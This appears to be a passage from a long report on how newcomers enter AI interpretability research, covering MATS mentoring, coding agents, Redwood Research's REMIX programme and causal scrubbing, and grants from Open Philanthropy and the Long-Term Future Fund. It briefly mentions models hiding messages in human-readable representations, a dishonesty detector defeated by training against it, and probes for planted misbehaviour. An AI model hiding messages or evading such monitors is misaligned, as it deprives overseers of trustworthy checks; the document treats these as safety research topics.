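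Whether mentors were right to supervise fellows depends on how good the fellows' papers are. Suppose a senior researcher would need 500 hours to write a paper alone. Eighteen hours of supervision is 3.6% of that, so the time is well spent if the supervised paper is worth at least about a twenty-eighth as much as the senior researcher's own. Including the hours spent on selection and teaching might double or triple that threshold, but it would still be low. This argument fails if the papers are worth almost nothing for safety, or if supervision takes up the part of the week when the mentor would have had their best idea.

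Both limits have since eased for MATS as a whole. Kidd describes it as well funded by Coefficient Giving. MATS had about 20 mentors for 63 fellows in winter 2023–24. For winter 2024–25, 78 people applied to be mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page announced 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Many of the new mentors share their fellows, so the nearly one-to-one ratio doesn't mean that each fellow has their own mentor, but the programme is clearly not short of willing mentors.

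Nanda's stream has stayed about the same size. He took ten people into the research phase in winter 2023–24 and planned for about eight in summer 2026, while MATS as a whole nearly doubled. More funding can add streams, but it can't increase the time Nanda has to mentor, and a newcomer with a different mentor may get worse advice.

MATS has tried to save mentors time by hiring research managers, who meet fellows every week, help them plan, and pass problems on to the mentor. The median mentor thought this had saved four hours over ten weeks, which is useful but not enough to take on many more fellows. Redwood Research had tried something more ambitious with REMIX.

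### What coding agents do to the beginner's job

A coding agent is an AI model that can write and run programs, then use the results to choose what to try next. Interpretability suits such agents for many of the reasons it suits beginners. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan called interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents, because most of the experiments happen in software and a researcher can test a claim by switching off the relevant part of the model.

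Agents can already do much of a typical starter project. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Tal Haklay and colleagues tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits, including the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. They told it which components mattered and asked it to work out what each one did. The agent proposed three to five hypotheses at a time, ran patching and other standard experiments, and revised its hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations were competitive with those of the human experts, though they usually didn't match perfectly.

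In one case the agent exposed a probable mistake by earlier researchers, who had described an attention head in a small Pythia model as one that attends to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

But a simpler system, which got a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one go, did about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments. The model also seemed to have memorised at least one of the published answers and could guess others from superficial clues, so the experiment is better evidence about explaining known circuits than about discovering new ones. Opus 4.1 dates from August 2025, though, and far more capable models are now available, so its score is best treated as a minimum.

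Senior researchers used to give small exploratory jobs to students, and some now give them to agents. The machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), used to ask a student to run a short experiment to see whether an idea was worth pursuing, but now gets that first answer from Claude Code and a few days of computing. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) argues more generally that coding assistants can do much of what computer scientists expect from junior researchers, and that choosing problems and checking results will matter more. If that's right, beginners lose some of the easy jobs that made them useful to a mentor, and need to start sooner on skills that take longer to learn, such as choosing problems and checking results.

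Agents probably raise the output of beginners who do get a project. Nanda was struck by how much better one cohort of his fellows was than the cohort six months earlier, and he attributes a good part of the improvement to better language models. That is one mentor's impression of two small groups, but some trials with programmers support it. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) summarises three randomised experiments in which 4,867 professional developers completed about 26% more tasks with an AI assistant, with larger gains for the less experienced. Another trial found that early-2025 tools made experienced developers 19% slower on software they already knew well. Newcomers to interpretability are much more like the developers in the first three experiments, and the tools have improved enormously since all of these trials.

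They may understand less of what they produce, though. In a 2026 experiment in the same paper, 69 students, researchers and developers completed more than twice as much of a task with AI help. Their median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%, a fairly small loss for such a large gain. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a starker result from 55 participants. Those with ChatGPT scored 0.89 on the coding tasks and those without it scored 0.69, but at a later follow-up 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall a single line of their code, compared with 4% of the others. Many good programmers would fail that test, since understanding a program doesn't require remembering its lines. Understanding the code matters more than usual in interpretability, because a patch applied to the wrong position can produce a good-looking but meaningless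 plot.

AI help makes selection harder. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had also been on teams for the major contests that ban AI. One explanation is that two people can submit equally good work with AI help while only one of them is learning, and that a test without AI can distinguish them. The study is observational, so weaker programmers may have relied on AI more.

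MATS and Nanda take opposite approaches to applicants' use of language models. MATS forbids it in every part of an application unless a particular test allows it. For the winter 2027 round, MATS also set a 20-minute reasoning test and, on its empirical track, added a research taste assessment and a coding assessment that takes three to five hours. Nanda strongly recommends that his applicants use language models, and supplies a file of papers, tutorials and code to paste into them. He wants to see how well people do research with the tools they would actually use, but he rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output.

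Nanda's approach makes sense for an open-ended task, since an applicant gains little by having an agent repeat a known circuit. But as agents get better at choosing questions and doubting their own results, the 12-hour written task will reveal less about whether the applicant can do either. The two-week sprint should be less affected, because applicants have to work with a partner and make many decisions in a row, but it is much more expensive. Nanda could check whether the written task has got worse by comparing how well its scores predict sprint performance now and in earlier rounds.

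Agents also produce more work to check. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) worry in *The Story is Not the Science* that agents now generate too much research for reviewers who only read the papers to keep up with. They propose evaluating interpretability research by running its code as well as reading its claims. Automated checks like these could catch a result that doesn't reproduce, but a mentor still has to notice when a reproducible result doesn't support the conclusion. If agents let a pair of fellows run three times as many experiments, and Nanda still sees them for 90 minutes a week, he has a third as much time for each experiment.

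## Redwood Research's attempt to scale up with newcomers

In autumn 2022, Redwood Research thought it had found a way to supervise many beginners without a senior researcher checking every result. Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022), in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, invited applications on 27 October for a research programme in Berkeley. Redwood expected to take 30 to 50 people for at least a month each, mostly in December and January, and would pay for their time, travel and housing. Applicants needed basic Python, linear algebra and some practice with a numerical programming library, but no experience of interpretability. Redwood was especially keen on people who had done experimental work in another science, such as biology or economics.

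Redwood had about 15 researchers at its peak, including people on work trials, so the newcomers would outnumber them by two or three to one. That makes REMIX the clearest deliberate test of how many beginners interpretability can take in at once.

### What Redwood wanted from REMIX

The first week was a course. On Monday the participants would learn Redwood's software for altering a model's internals. On Tuesday they would reproduce known results about induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. By Friday they would be repeating parts of Redwood's own work on the indirect object task. They would then split into small groups to work, by default, on questions that Redwood's staff had chosen. Each group would pick a behavior of a language model, probably GPT-2 small, and try to explain how the model produces it.

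Redwood hoped the newcomers would produce useful research. It had explained a handful of model behaviours and didn't know how far the findings carried over to other tasks or models. A larger collection of explanations would help, and any one of them might reveal something unexpected. Redwood also thought it might hire people who did well, and that the others would leave with skills they could use elsewhere in interpretability. It also wanted practice at running large joint projects, in case AI safety one day needed a huge one.

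Ease of entry was part of Nadeau and colleagues' pitch to applicants. They called interpretability an unusual science because controlled experiments are easy, yet people know very little about what they will find. Since the field was so small, they thought a participant could plausibly make an important discovery.

Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, said his best guess was that the direct value of the research would justify the money spent on the programme, and probably the organisers' time too. But he saw strong reasons for doubt, because large groups don't usually make progress on research in this way. The decision therefore depended partly on "more boring, capacity-building considerations", meaning training people and getting experience with large projects.

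Organisers rarely write this down before the event. Shlegeris's statement shows that training was part of Redwood's reason for running a large programme, but he didn't say that Redwood had picked interpretability over another field because beginners could do it. Redwood already believed in the subject, and in the same announcement it called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover.

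### Causal scrubbing, the planned quality control

Before 2022, Redwood thought a large group of researchers would produce unreliable work, because the field had no clear standard of evidence for an explanation. A reviewer had to understand both the model and the proposed explanation and then use their judgement. That takes senior researchers' time, which a large programme lacks. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) described an automatic test for explanations. REMIX participants could explore with any technique, but Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for every serious result they submitted for internal review.

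Activation patching usually tests one component at a time. Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation, by making all the replacements that should be harmless if the explanation is right. Suppose a small network reads three numbers and answers whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The test goes like this:

1. State the hypothesis. Part A checks the first number and part B checks the second. Part D answers yes if either check succeeds. Part C also feeds into D but doesn't matter.
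2. Pick an example, such as (5, 6, 7), where the right answer is yes.
3. Work backwards from the output. If the hypothesis is right, D's activation on any other "yes" example should do just as well, so pick one at random, say (8, 0, 4).
4. Find activations to feed into D. A's can come from any example that matches (8, 0, 4) in having a first number above 3, such as (6, 1, 9). B's can come from any example whose second number is 3 or less, such as (2, 3, 5). C's can come from anywhere, say (1, 7, 2).
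5. Run D on this patchwork and compare its answer with the right answer for the original example.
6. Repeat with many random choices and take the average.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should do about as well with the replaced activations as it did before. The number of replacements grows quickly when an explanation covers several layers. Redwood also tested a small model that judges whether a string of parentheses balances, and the test of its full explanation of that model combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

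Researchers usually measure the result by the model's loss, a number that is higher when its predictions are worse. The score is

fraction of loss recovered = (L baseline − L scrubbed) / (L baseline − L original)

where L original is the loss of the untouched model and L scrubbed is the loss after the replacements. L baseline stands for an explanation that explains nothing. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* calculates it by shuffling the right answers among the examples, so that the model's outputs have no connection with them. A score of 100% means the model lost nothing, and 0% means it did no better than the baseline. The score can also go above 100% or below zero, so it isn't a true fraction.

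### The result on induction heads

Redwood's best-known use of the method was on induction heads, which many researchers thought they understood. In the standard account, a model reads a passage about a Mr. Dursley and splits his name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". An attention head in the first layer marks "ley" as the token that came after "urs". When the text later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head in the next layer looks for a token with that mark, finds "ley" and copies it to the output.

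*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard account of these heads on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, using text where repeating a pattern tends to help prediction. The model's original loss was 0.160. When Redwood's researchers gave the induction heads activations from unrelated text, the loss rose by 0.053 to 0.213. The standard account recovered only 35% of that increase, which implies a scrubbed loss of about 0.194.

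The researchers also tested the parts of the account separately. The part about what the head copies recovered 90%, the part about the mark 79%, and the part about what the head searches for only 51%. The head often matches on the last three tokens, and it uses information from several first-layer heads that the standard account leaves out. After four rounds of changes, the researchers' explanation recovered 86%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.167. An earlier, looser version had reached 91%, but they preferred the more definite claims of the later one.

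The standard account still describes a real mechanism, but it leaves out a lot of what surrounds it. Some of the people who wrote the main paper on induction heads guessed roughly the right score when Redwood's researchers described the experiment to them. They seem to have known that they were simplifying, but a newcomer who learnt the account from a tutorial probably wouldn't know that it was simplified.

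### Why a good score doesn't confirm an explanation

Redwood told REMIX applicants that causal scrubbing could reject explanations but not confirm them. A bad score counts against an explanation because it means that a replacement that would have been harmless, if the explanation were right, hurt the model's performance. But a false explanation can still make a true prediction, so a good score is weaker evidence.

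*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which the right answer is the sum of a list of numbers, the last of which is always −1 or +1. The model adds up the whole list and then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. Someone wrongly proposes that the model ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing tests this by replacing the last number with the last number of another list chosen at random. Half the time the number is the same and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time a −1 replaces a +1 and the error falls to 0. In the remaining quarter a +1 replaces a −1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation scores 100%, although a researcher who checked the examples one by one would have seen that it was wrong.

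A simpler way to get a good score is to propose that every part of the model matters in every detail. This permits no replacements, so the hypothesis scores 100% without explaining anything. Causal scrubbing also can't tell which of two properties a component detects if they always occur together in the test data.

Middling scores are also hard for a reviewer to interpret from the percentage alone. Redwood's full explanation of the parentheses model scored 72%, with a loss of 1.22. Only 26% of the test strings balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have had a loss of 0.57, or about 87% on Redwood's scale. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the scrubbed model is extremely confident and incurs a large loss on each mistake, while the simple program's moderate estimate limits its loss.

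In a comment some months later, Shlegeris said his biggest regret about the research was that he had thought he knew how to interpret these numbers. He wanted to judge explanations instead by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. So REMIX could probably use the test to reject bad work, but someone experienced still had to decide whether an explanation that scored 72% was any good.

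One reader of Redwood Research's post worried that causal scrubbing was too strict a test of whether a circuit is legitimate. That is a fair concern if a researcher claims to have found only part of a mechanism, but it's hard to see how a claim to have explained the whole behaviour could be true and still fail the test badly.

### The streetlight problem

Shlegeris also warned applicants that the research might not be very useful. His main worry was that Redwood had picked behaviours to study because it expected them to be easy to explain. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the mistake of searching only where the light is good. He suspected that tasks with a simple rule behind them, like the indirect object task, were exceptions, and that language models mostly rely on huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb.

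His contrasting example was the choice between "is" and "was", which a language model makes constantly and which accounts for a relatively large part of its loss. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, studied how models with two to four layers make this choice, and he and Shlegeris describe the work in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in 2025. Greenblatt rewrote the model as a sum of terms. The first terms covered the effect of each earlier word alone, the next covered words in combination, and so on, with each set correcting the ones before. He then read an enormous amount of web text to work out what the terms were doing.

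Greenblatt found many small effects. The model might give "is" a higher probability after a certain word, raise it further if the word had a capital letter, and then lower it because of another word nearby. He couldn't find a short way to write it all down, or any obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another model. Shlegeris says the lesson he took from this was that "what models are doing is cursed and complicated".

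Greenblatt thinks the published successes can mislead people for a related reason. A researcher changes a component, sees the behaviour change, and announces how the model does the task, even though the component may account for only a small part of the effect. He adds that his evidence comes from very small models and may not fully carry over to larger ones. Redwood published hardly any of this work, so outsiders can't check it as they can the induction-head result.

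Stephen Casper makes a similar complaint in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. He thought interpretability researchers had rarely solved a problem that wasn't chosen to suit their methods, so he set them puzzles. Two researchers solved the puzzles and checked their answers with tests in the style of causal scrubbing. So causal scrubbing was useful to people outside Redwood, at least on small models built for a single task.

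The streetlight problem is especially hard for a programme like REMIX to avoid, because newcomers need questions they can finish in a month, and even a strong full-time researcher had failed to solve "is" versus "was". Shlegeris still thought easy cases were worth studying, because so few behaviours had been explained and each new example had taught him something. But he said it was quite believable that the returns would fall after ten or so more projects. Working in groups of three, 30 to 50 people would carry out 10 to 17 projects, so by his rough guess one successful round of REMIX could have used up most of the value in this kind of work.

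### What came out of the programme

REMIX went ahead as planned, but Redwood Research's page on the programme gives no attendance figure. The following spring, critics put attendance at 30 to 50, the same range as in the announcement, so they may have taken it from there.

REMIX's clearest product is *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which came out in April 2023. It presents ACDC, a program that searches a model for the connections that matter to a given behaviour, a job the REMIX groups had largely been doing by hand. According to the acknowledgements, the work would not have been possible without Redwood's support through REMIX, and Oliver Hayman worked on an earlier prototype during the programme. The paper is a success for REMIX, but not quite a case of a beginner making a discovery within a month, because Arthur Conmy, one of its authors, had already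 worked on the indirect object circuit.

Redwood also released its code and some of the training materials. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a paper supported by the Long-Term Future Fund, used both, so REMIX contributed indirectly to one of the more careful critiques of Redwood's method.

During the programme's week-long break in December, Shlegeris spent some time alone in the classroom where he had been giving talks. He recalls in the podcast that he walked around asking himself whether mechanistic interpretability made sense and whether it deserved so much of Redwood's effort. By then the researchers had run causal scrubbing on several explanations from earlier work, and the low scores had shaken them. He had also begun to list the safety problems that could be solved only by looking inside a model. For most of them, the sensible first project didn't involve producing the kind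 of explanation his participants were working on.

Greenblatt remembers the doubts starting earlier, with Redwood already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. If that's right, the organisers brought dozens of people to Berkeley for research they had started to doubt. The capacity-building reasons would still have applied, though less strongly, because there is less point in training people in a method you may soon give up. But both men were looking back after more than two years, and in October 2022 Redwood was still telling applicants how promising the work was.

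### Criticism of Redwood's growth, and its reply

In spring 2023, a group of anonymous critics, two of them technical AI safety researchers, published a long assessment of Redwood. They thought it had grown too fast for its experience. Its most experienced machine learning researcher had worked at OpenAI for four years, which they considered comparable to the experience of a new PhD graduate. About ten people had left in rounds of layoffs and resignations. The critics gathered from conversations that many REMIX projects had lacked proper mentorship and had failed in ways that more supervision would have prevented. They had also heard that Redwood meant to drop the line of research within about six months, and asked whether the programme could have been worth running even on optimistic assumptions.

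These reports are second-hand, come from people who said they might have something to gain, and don't include the number of projects that failed. But Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, accepted the central point. He replied that trying to scale up too quickly was Redwood's most important mistake, and that it had put stress on inexperienced managers and given some staff an unexpectedly bad time. He thought Redwood had grown before it had a clear idea of what kind of research it was trying to produce.

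Thomas also said that Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who both worked at Redwood's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had raised this concern with him several times. At the time he had worried that waiting for more clarity would slow Redwood's learning and deny people the chance to contribute. So the pressure to expand seems to have come from Redwood, while people at its funder urged caution. But Open Philanthropy kept funding Redwood, and Thomas was writing about the growth of the whole organisation, not REMIX in particular.

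Thomas disagreed with the critics about the quality of the research. They had singled out the paper on the indirect object circuit as Redwood's best interpretability work, but he thought causal scrubbing was substantially more important. His view is easier to defend if you value the method for showing how incomplete existing explanations were. Shlegeris later described its main contribution that way, as negative results about interpretability.

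Those results changed Redwood more than the field. Shlegeris thinks causal scrubbing saw little adoption because it's annoying to implement and makes researchers' explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that it had worked reasonably well on small models, and that an earlier explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up under it. In theoretical work, Geiger (2025) still counts causal scrubbing among about ten methods, including activation patching, that fit into a single mathematical account of what it means for a simple explanation to match a complicated system.

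### Redwood's turn away from interpretability

Redwood stopped working on interpretability within a few months of publishing causal scrubbing. Shlegeris has since written that he is glad it stopped and wishes it had never bothered with the subject. In the podcast, Greenblatt suggests that the right choice might have been to "not do interpretability", and Shlegeris agrees. He thinks they should have spent the time working out how AI was likely to develop and what a realistic safety plan would look like, which would have led them to their later research sooner.

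In the same conversation, Shlegeris also considers a milder lesson, that Redwood could have lowered its ambitions and worked like the first biologists with a microscope, looking at whatever seemed interesting and reporting what it saw. He still believes interpretability may be worth doing for other reasons, but he has given up on Redwood's original goal of faithfully explaining how a realistic model produces a large part of its behaviour. Nanda has given up on much the same goal and stayed in the field, so Redwood's experience doesn't show that everyone else should have left.

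For the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for problems where access to a model's internals should work better than testing it from outside, and in several cases simple methods did better than sophisticated ones. It then moved to AI control. Its first control paper took about four months, with two or three people working on it on average. Shlegeris attributes some of that speed to luck. Greenblatt thinks many projects go faster when very few people are responsible for the whole project, whereas Redwood had started REMIX partly to practise running large projects.

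## What grantmakers funded and the reasons they gave

A year before REMIX, Redwood's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), invited anyone with a suitable project to apply for interpretability research funding. The call is a good place to look for a funder's reasons because Open Philanthropy published it before seeing any applications. A grantmaker might back interpretability because it could make AI safer, because researchers can make progress on it now, because it trains people, or because it's cheap. The complaint that ease of entry steered the field is mostly about the last two reasons, so it matters how often funders gave them.

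### The 2021 call for proposals

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals for projects on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the call, offered grants of up to $1 million lasting up to two years, and anyone could apply, including individuals. Interpretability was one of four research directions, all offered on the same terms. The others were measuring risks, improving the human feedback that models learn from, and making models truthful.

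In *Interpretability*, Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published a description of the field that Chris Olah, its best-known advocate, had written for them. Applicants got their account of what was worth doing from this description. Olah had led research at OpenAI that tried to identify the algorithms encoded in the weights of image-recognition networks, and he had recently co-founded Anthropic.

Olah's main argument was that interpretability could make AI safer by helping auditors find problems nobody had thought to test for. Software engineers catch many unexpected faults by reading code, and auditors could do the same for neural networks if researchers could translate the weights into something similarly readable. As evidence that this might work, he cited CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Researchers had found neurons in it for religion, pregnancy, mental health and other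 personal characteristics, at a time when most work on bias looked at only a few categories such as race and gender. Testers hadn't been looking for these neurons, though the discovery is fairly mild compared with finding that a model deceives its developers.

Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a model to a looser account of the whole. He also recommended studying individual features and circuits as a "starter project" because the work had "comparatively low research risk". He wrote that people could reliably find something new and get a fairly interesting result.

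A funder's call therefore included ease of entry among the reasons for a kind of research. But Olah was telling newcomers where to begin within interpretability. He wasn't arguing that Open Philanthropy should choose interpretability over other safety work because beginners could do it, and he didn't mention cost. His point belongs under tractability and training. He also had scientific reasons for starting small. Practice with circuits helps researchers avoid describing things that aren't in the model, and similar features often recur in different models, so explaining one model may help explain the next.

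Olah acknowledged that the main weakness of this approach was scale. The largest circuit anyone had worked out, for detecting curves in images, had about 50,000 weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. He hoped researchers could close the gap by finding structure that repeats. For example, an image network may have many curve detectors that differ only in angle, and someone who understands one mostly understands the rest. Shortcuts like this had simplified some circuits by a factor of up to 50, but the same reduction in GPT-3 would still have left it 70,000 times larger than the curve circuit.

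Another hope was that auditors could ignore most of a large model. Olah imagined researchers finding that 0.1% of a network did all its social reasoning, so that anyone checking for deception could concentrate on that part. Beckstead and Bergal said they were particularly interested in proposals about scaling, which would take the field beyond explaining small circuits.

Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop the method of training models from human feedback, commented on Olah's section that he was very excited about research on small parts of models "without worrying too much about scalability". His reasons were all about safety. He thought interpretability could provide convincing warnings of future risks, that it played a big part in many existing plans for aligned AI, and that it would probably help in ways nobody could predict. Christiano hadn't worked in the area himself, but his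 comment shows that someone could favour the kind of small project that suits a beginner without caring whether a beginner did it.

### Who received the money

In 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* listed a total of $14,459,002 for the grants that came out of this call. Open Philanthropy updated the total to $15,700,072 in March 2024. Both totals cover every research direction, not just interpretability.

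The later list has three new names: Surya Ganguli under interpretability, and Daniel Kang and David Krueger under other directions. These late additions probably explain the extra $1,241,070. That would average about $414,000 each, a plausible size for grants of this kind.

The five interpretability recipients on the later list are all academics:

- David Bau, Northeastern University
- Eugene Belilovsky, Concordia University
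- Ruth Fong, Princeton University
- Surya Ganguli, Stanford University
- Roger Grosse, University of Toronto

The 2022 list also included two people with no institution listed, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang. The later list omits them and two similar recipients in other directions, so Open Philanthropy may have stopped listing individuals. MacDiarmid later led the work on probes for planted misbehaviour.

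Open Philanthropy didn't say how much each person received. If the five academics got the average amount for the 23 people on the later list, interpretability received about $3.4 million, or 22% of the total.

These were established researchers who didn't need a first project. Some of the money probably paid for doctoral students new to interpretability, but most university grants support students new to their field. Open Philanthropy later gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on large language models.

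### The Long-Term Future Fund's reasons

Beginners were more likely to get money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal, who helped run the 2021 call, also chaired the fund, and Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of its money in 2022. The fund began to distance itself from Open Philanthropy in August 2023.

Its managers sometimes explain their grants at length, including their doubts. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the 16 months from January 2022, and one by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues covers the next 11. The table gives the main reasons for five grants to do or publish research on model internals. Many of the reasons concern the applicant rather than how easy the field is to enter.

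| Recipient and project | Amount | Manager's main reasons | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom, circuits in a model trained to choose actions | $50,000 | Neglected and very relevant to safety; promising first result | Safety value, applicant |
| Leap Laboratories, a new interpretability organisation | $195,000 | Founder's earlier research; results easy to check | Applicant, tractability |
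| Four people from a MATS project, detecting dishonesty from activations | $167,480 | Might improve monitoring; strong references; good for new teams to try | Safety value, applicant, training |
| Alexander Turner, interpretability and how models acquire values | $220,000 | High-quality work in a direction the manager doubted | Applicant |
| Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, turning blog posts into academic papers | $40,000 | Good research; could draw in academics and save senior researchers' time | Applicant, training, low cost |

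Thomas Larsen, who assessed the four-person team, asked whether the project would help if it worked and how likely the team was to succeed. He expected slightly better monitoring at best, and he thought the detector would fail if developers trained a model until the detector stopped flagging it. None of the four had an established research record, but two respected researchers had recommended them, and Larsen liked seeing new teams attempt alignment research. That last reason is close to paying people to learn by trying, but he applied it to alignment in general, not specifically to interpretability.

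Larsen also considered what Bloom would do without a grant. Bloom had been one of the top three participants in his ARENA course, and Larsen encouraged him to apply for engineering jobs at safety organisations, which he thought were usually more productive than working alone. But those jobs were very competitive, and if Bloom didn't get one, Larsen thought it would be great to pay him to do independent research. The grant would then keep someone in safety research who might otherwise have had no job in it.

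Matthew Gray came closest to praising interpretability for being easy. Explaining the grant to Leap Laboratories, he wrote that one of the main benefits of interpretability is that it is "easy to verify and replicate". One could infer that newcomers might have an advantage in this field, because a grantmaker who can check a result quickly can also judge an unknown applicant quickly. But Gray was mainly impressed by the founder's research at MATS, where she and a colleague had discovered strange words that made language models behave oddly.

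Oliver Habryka, who assessed Turner's grant, wasn't very excited about the research directions Turner kept choosing. He still thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years, because Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from work he thought would be fruitless. Habryka thought it especially important to reward research that showed he might have been wrong.

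Fund managers sometimes gave low cost as a reason for a grant, but mostly for subjects other than interpretability. The clearest example is a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer to rent graphics cards for his first technical safety project. He wanted to test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones, which is not an interpretability experiment. Zhang and colleagues said the fund was excited because the project was "cheap and tractable" and addressed an obvious difficulty in alignment. The managers also called a retreat on decision theory cheap, and a year's support for the YouTube educator Robert Miles fairly cheap for its likely effect.

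Only one argument for interpretability in the table is based on low cost, and it concerns publication. Thiergart and MacDiarmid had already finished most of the research, and the fund paid for them to work with outside writers on academic versions of it. The fund's managers thought this would cost less than asking senior alignment researchers to adopt academic conventions. They also worried that better ways of steering models could help companies sell more capable AI.

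These written explanations cover only a small fraction of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, and Zhang and colleagues say the grants they highlighted are probably unrepresentative. In answer to a reader's question, the fund guessed that its managers explicitly estimated expected value for 5% to 20% of grants.

### Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham

The fund's best-known interpretability grants went to Logan Smith, whom it first supported for other work. It paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, or about $160,000. The January 2022 grant was for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers, and the September 2022 grant was for shard theory, which tries to explain how rewards during training form a model's values. Only the October 2023 grant, for sparse autoencoders, had interpretability as its stated purpose. The fund had by then supported Smith for well over a year,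 so it could hardly have chosen Smith because interpretability was easy to enter.

The subject of Hoagy Cunningham's grants changed similarly. He received $20,000 in October 2022 to study how to stop models from hiding messages in representations meant to be human-readable. A year later, the fund gave him $35,923 to draft a paper on sparse autoencoders by the end of his time at MATS and to continue the research.

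By then, Smith and Cunningham's team had published its first results. Linchuan Zhang, the later report's main author, thought the 2023 work on sparse autoencoders, by independent researchers and by Anthropic, was among the year's most meaningful advances in AI safety, though he said he wasn't an expert. A senior safety researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed with his description of the independent work, and thought Anthropic's version was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but wasn't fully convinced.

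Zhang gave a safety reason for praising these grants, but he wrote it after seeing the results, so it explains why the fund was pleased with them better than why it made them.

### How much of the fund's money went to interpretability

Interpretability's share of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants rose sharply. About a dozen of the 327 grants it made from January 2022 to April 2023 (4%) mention interpretability in their descriptions. In the following 11 months, the fund made 141 grants worth $5.36 million. Its public report describes 128 of them, worth $4.91 million, and omits the other 13 at the recipients' request. Thirty-one of the described grants (about 24%) mention interpretability or sparse autoencoders, and they total $1.57 million.

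| Subject of grant, May 2023 to early 2024 | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 31 | $1.57 million |
| AI governance, policy and strategy | About 12 | $250,000 |
| Debate and other ways to supervise more capable AI | 3 | $153,000 |
| All AI grants, including training and outreach | About 106 | $4.3 million |

Interpretability made up about 29% of the AI grants and 36% of the AI grant money. Much of the gap comes from one anonymous grant of $275,000 for an interpretability research platform. The median interpretability grant in the main list was about $41,000.

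The rise from 4% is partly due to more detailed descriptions in the later report. Those in the earlier report are often a single short phrase, such as "AI safety research". But the added detail is unlikely to explain all of a sixfold increase. The fund didn't publish the number of applicants in each subject, so it could have favoured interpretability or received many more applications for it.

Many of these grants paid people to learn. Nathaniel Monson received $70,000 to spend six months moving into alignment research, and one of his goals was to solve a problem from Nanda's list of 200. After MATS, Keith Wynroe got $22,395 for five more months of learning and projects, and Chris Mathwin got $28,325 for six months of independent research. An anonymous recipient got $7,400 to continue working part-time under Nanda. Someone else received $63,242 for a six-month move into alignment that included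 learning linear algebra and probability and doing mechanistic interpretability.

Applicants usually wrote the grant descriptions themselves, with occasional changes by fund managers, so the descriptions are not direct evidence that the fund valued interpretability as a training ground. They show what the money was for and that the fund was willing to pay for learning. Any claim that it preferred interpretability because newcomers could learn it quickly is an inference from the pattern of grants.

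Some of the evidence counts against that inference. Seventeen of the descriptions mention MATS, and five of those (29%) also mention interpretability, which matches interpretability's share of all the AI grants. (Two others involve studying a model's internals without using the word.) Most of the MATS-related grants were for other subjects, such as making models forget dangerous knowledge, testing whether models recognise their own writing, or using debate to supervise them. The fund seems to have been willing to support people from MATS whatever they worked on. Its managers also used a typical MATS graduate as a benchmark when deciding whether to pay a Stanford student's tuition.

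In the same report, Zhang and colleagues said the fund would be stricter about mechanistic interpretability in future, a change they described as mild or moderate. They thought recent advances, including some by the fund's own grantees, had attracted enough money and jobs from elsewhere to make the field less neglected. They also wanted to encourage technical safety work on other subjects, though they remained broadly optimistic about interpretability. A funder whose main aim was to get as many newcomers started as cheaply as possible would have had little reason to become stricter, since the outside money and jobs would have made interpretability even easier to enter.

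### Grants for teaching and tools

Some grants were explicitly for bringing people into interpretability. Open Philanthropy gave $737,000 over two years to the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, which Atticus Geiger leads. The grant paid for research, open course materials on mechanistic interpretability, and a mentorship programme. Open Philanthropy didn't publish a breakdown, so the share meant for beginners is unknown. The whole amount would have paid for about 18 of Smith's six-month stipends.

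The Long-Term Future Fund made a smaller grant of this kind in December 2023, giving Brian Tan $61,460 for WhiteBox Research to run a nine-month pilot of a mechanistic interpretability training programme in Manila. Earlier that year, it had given $4,300 to help two people take part in REMIX.

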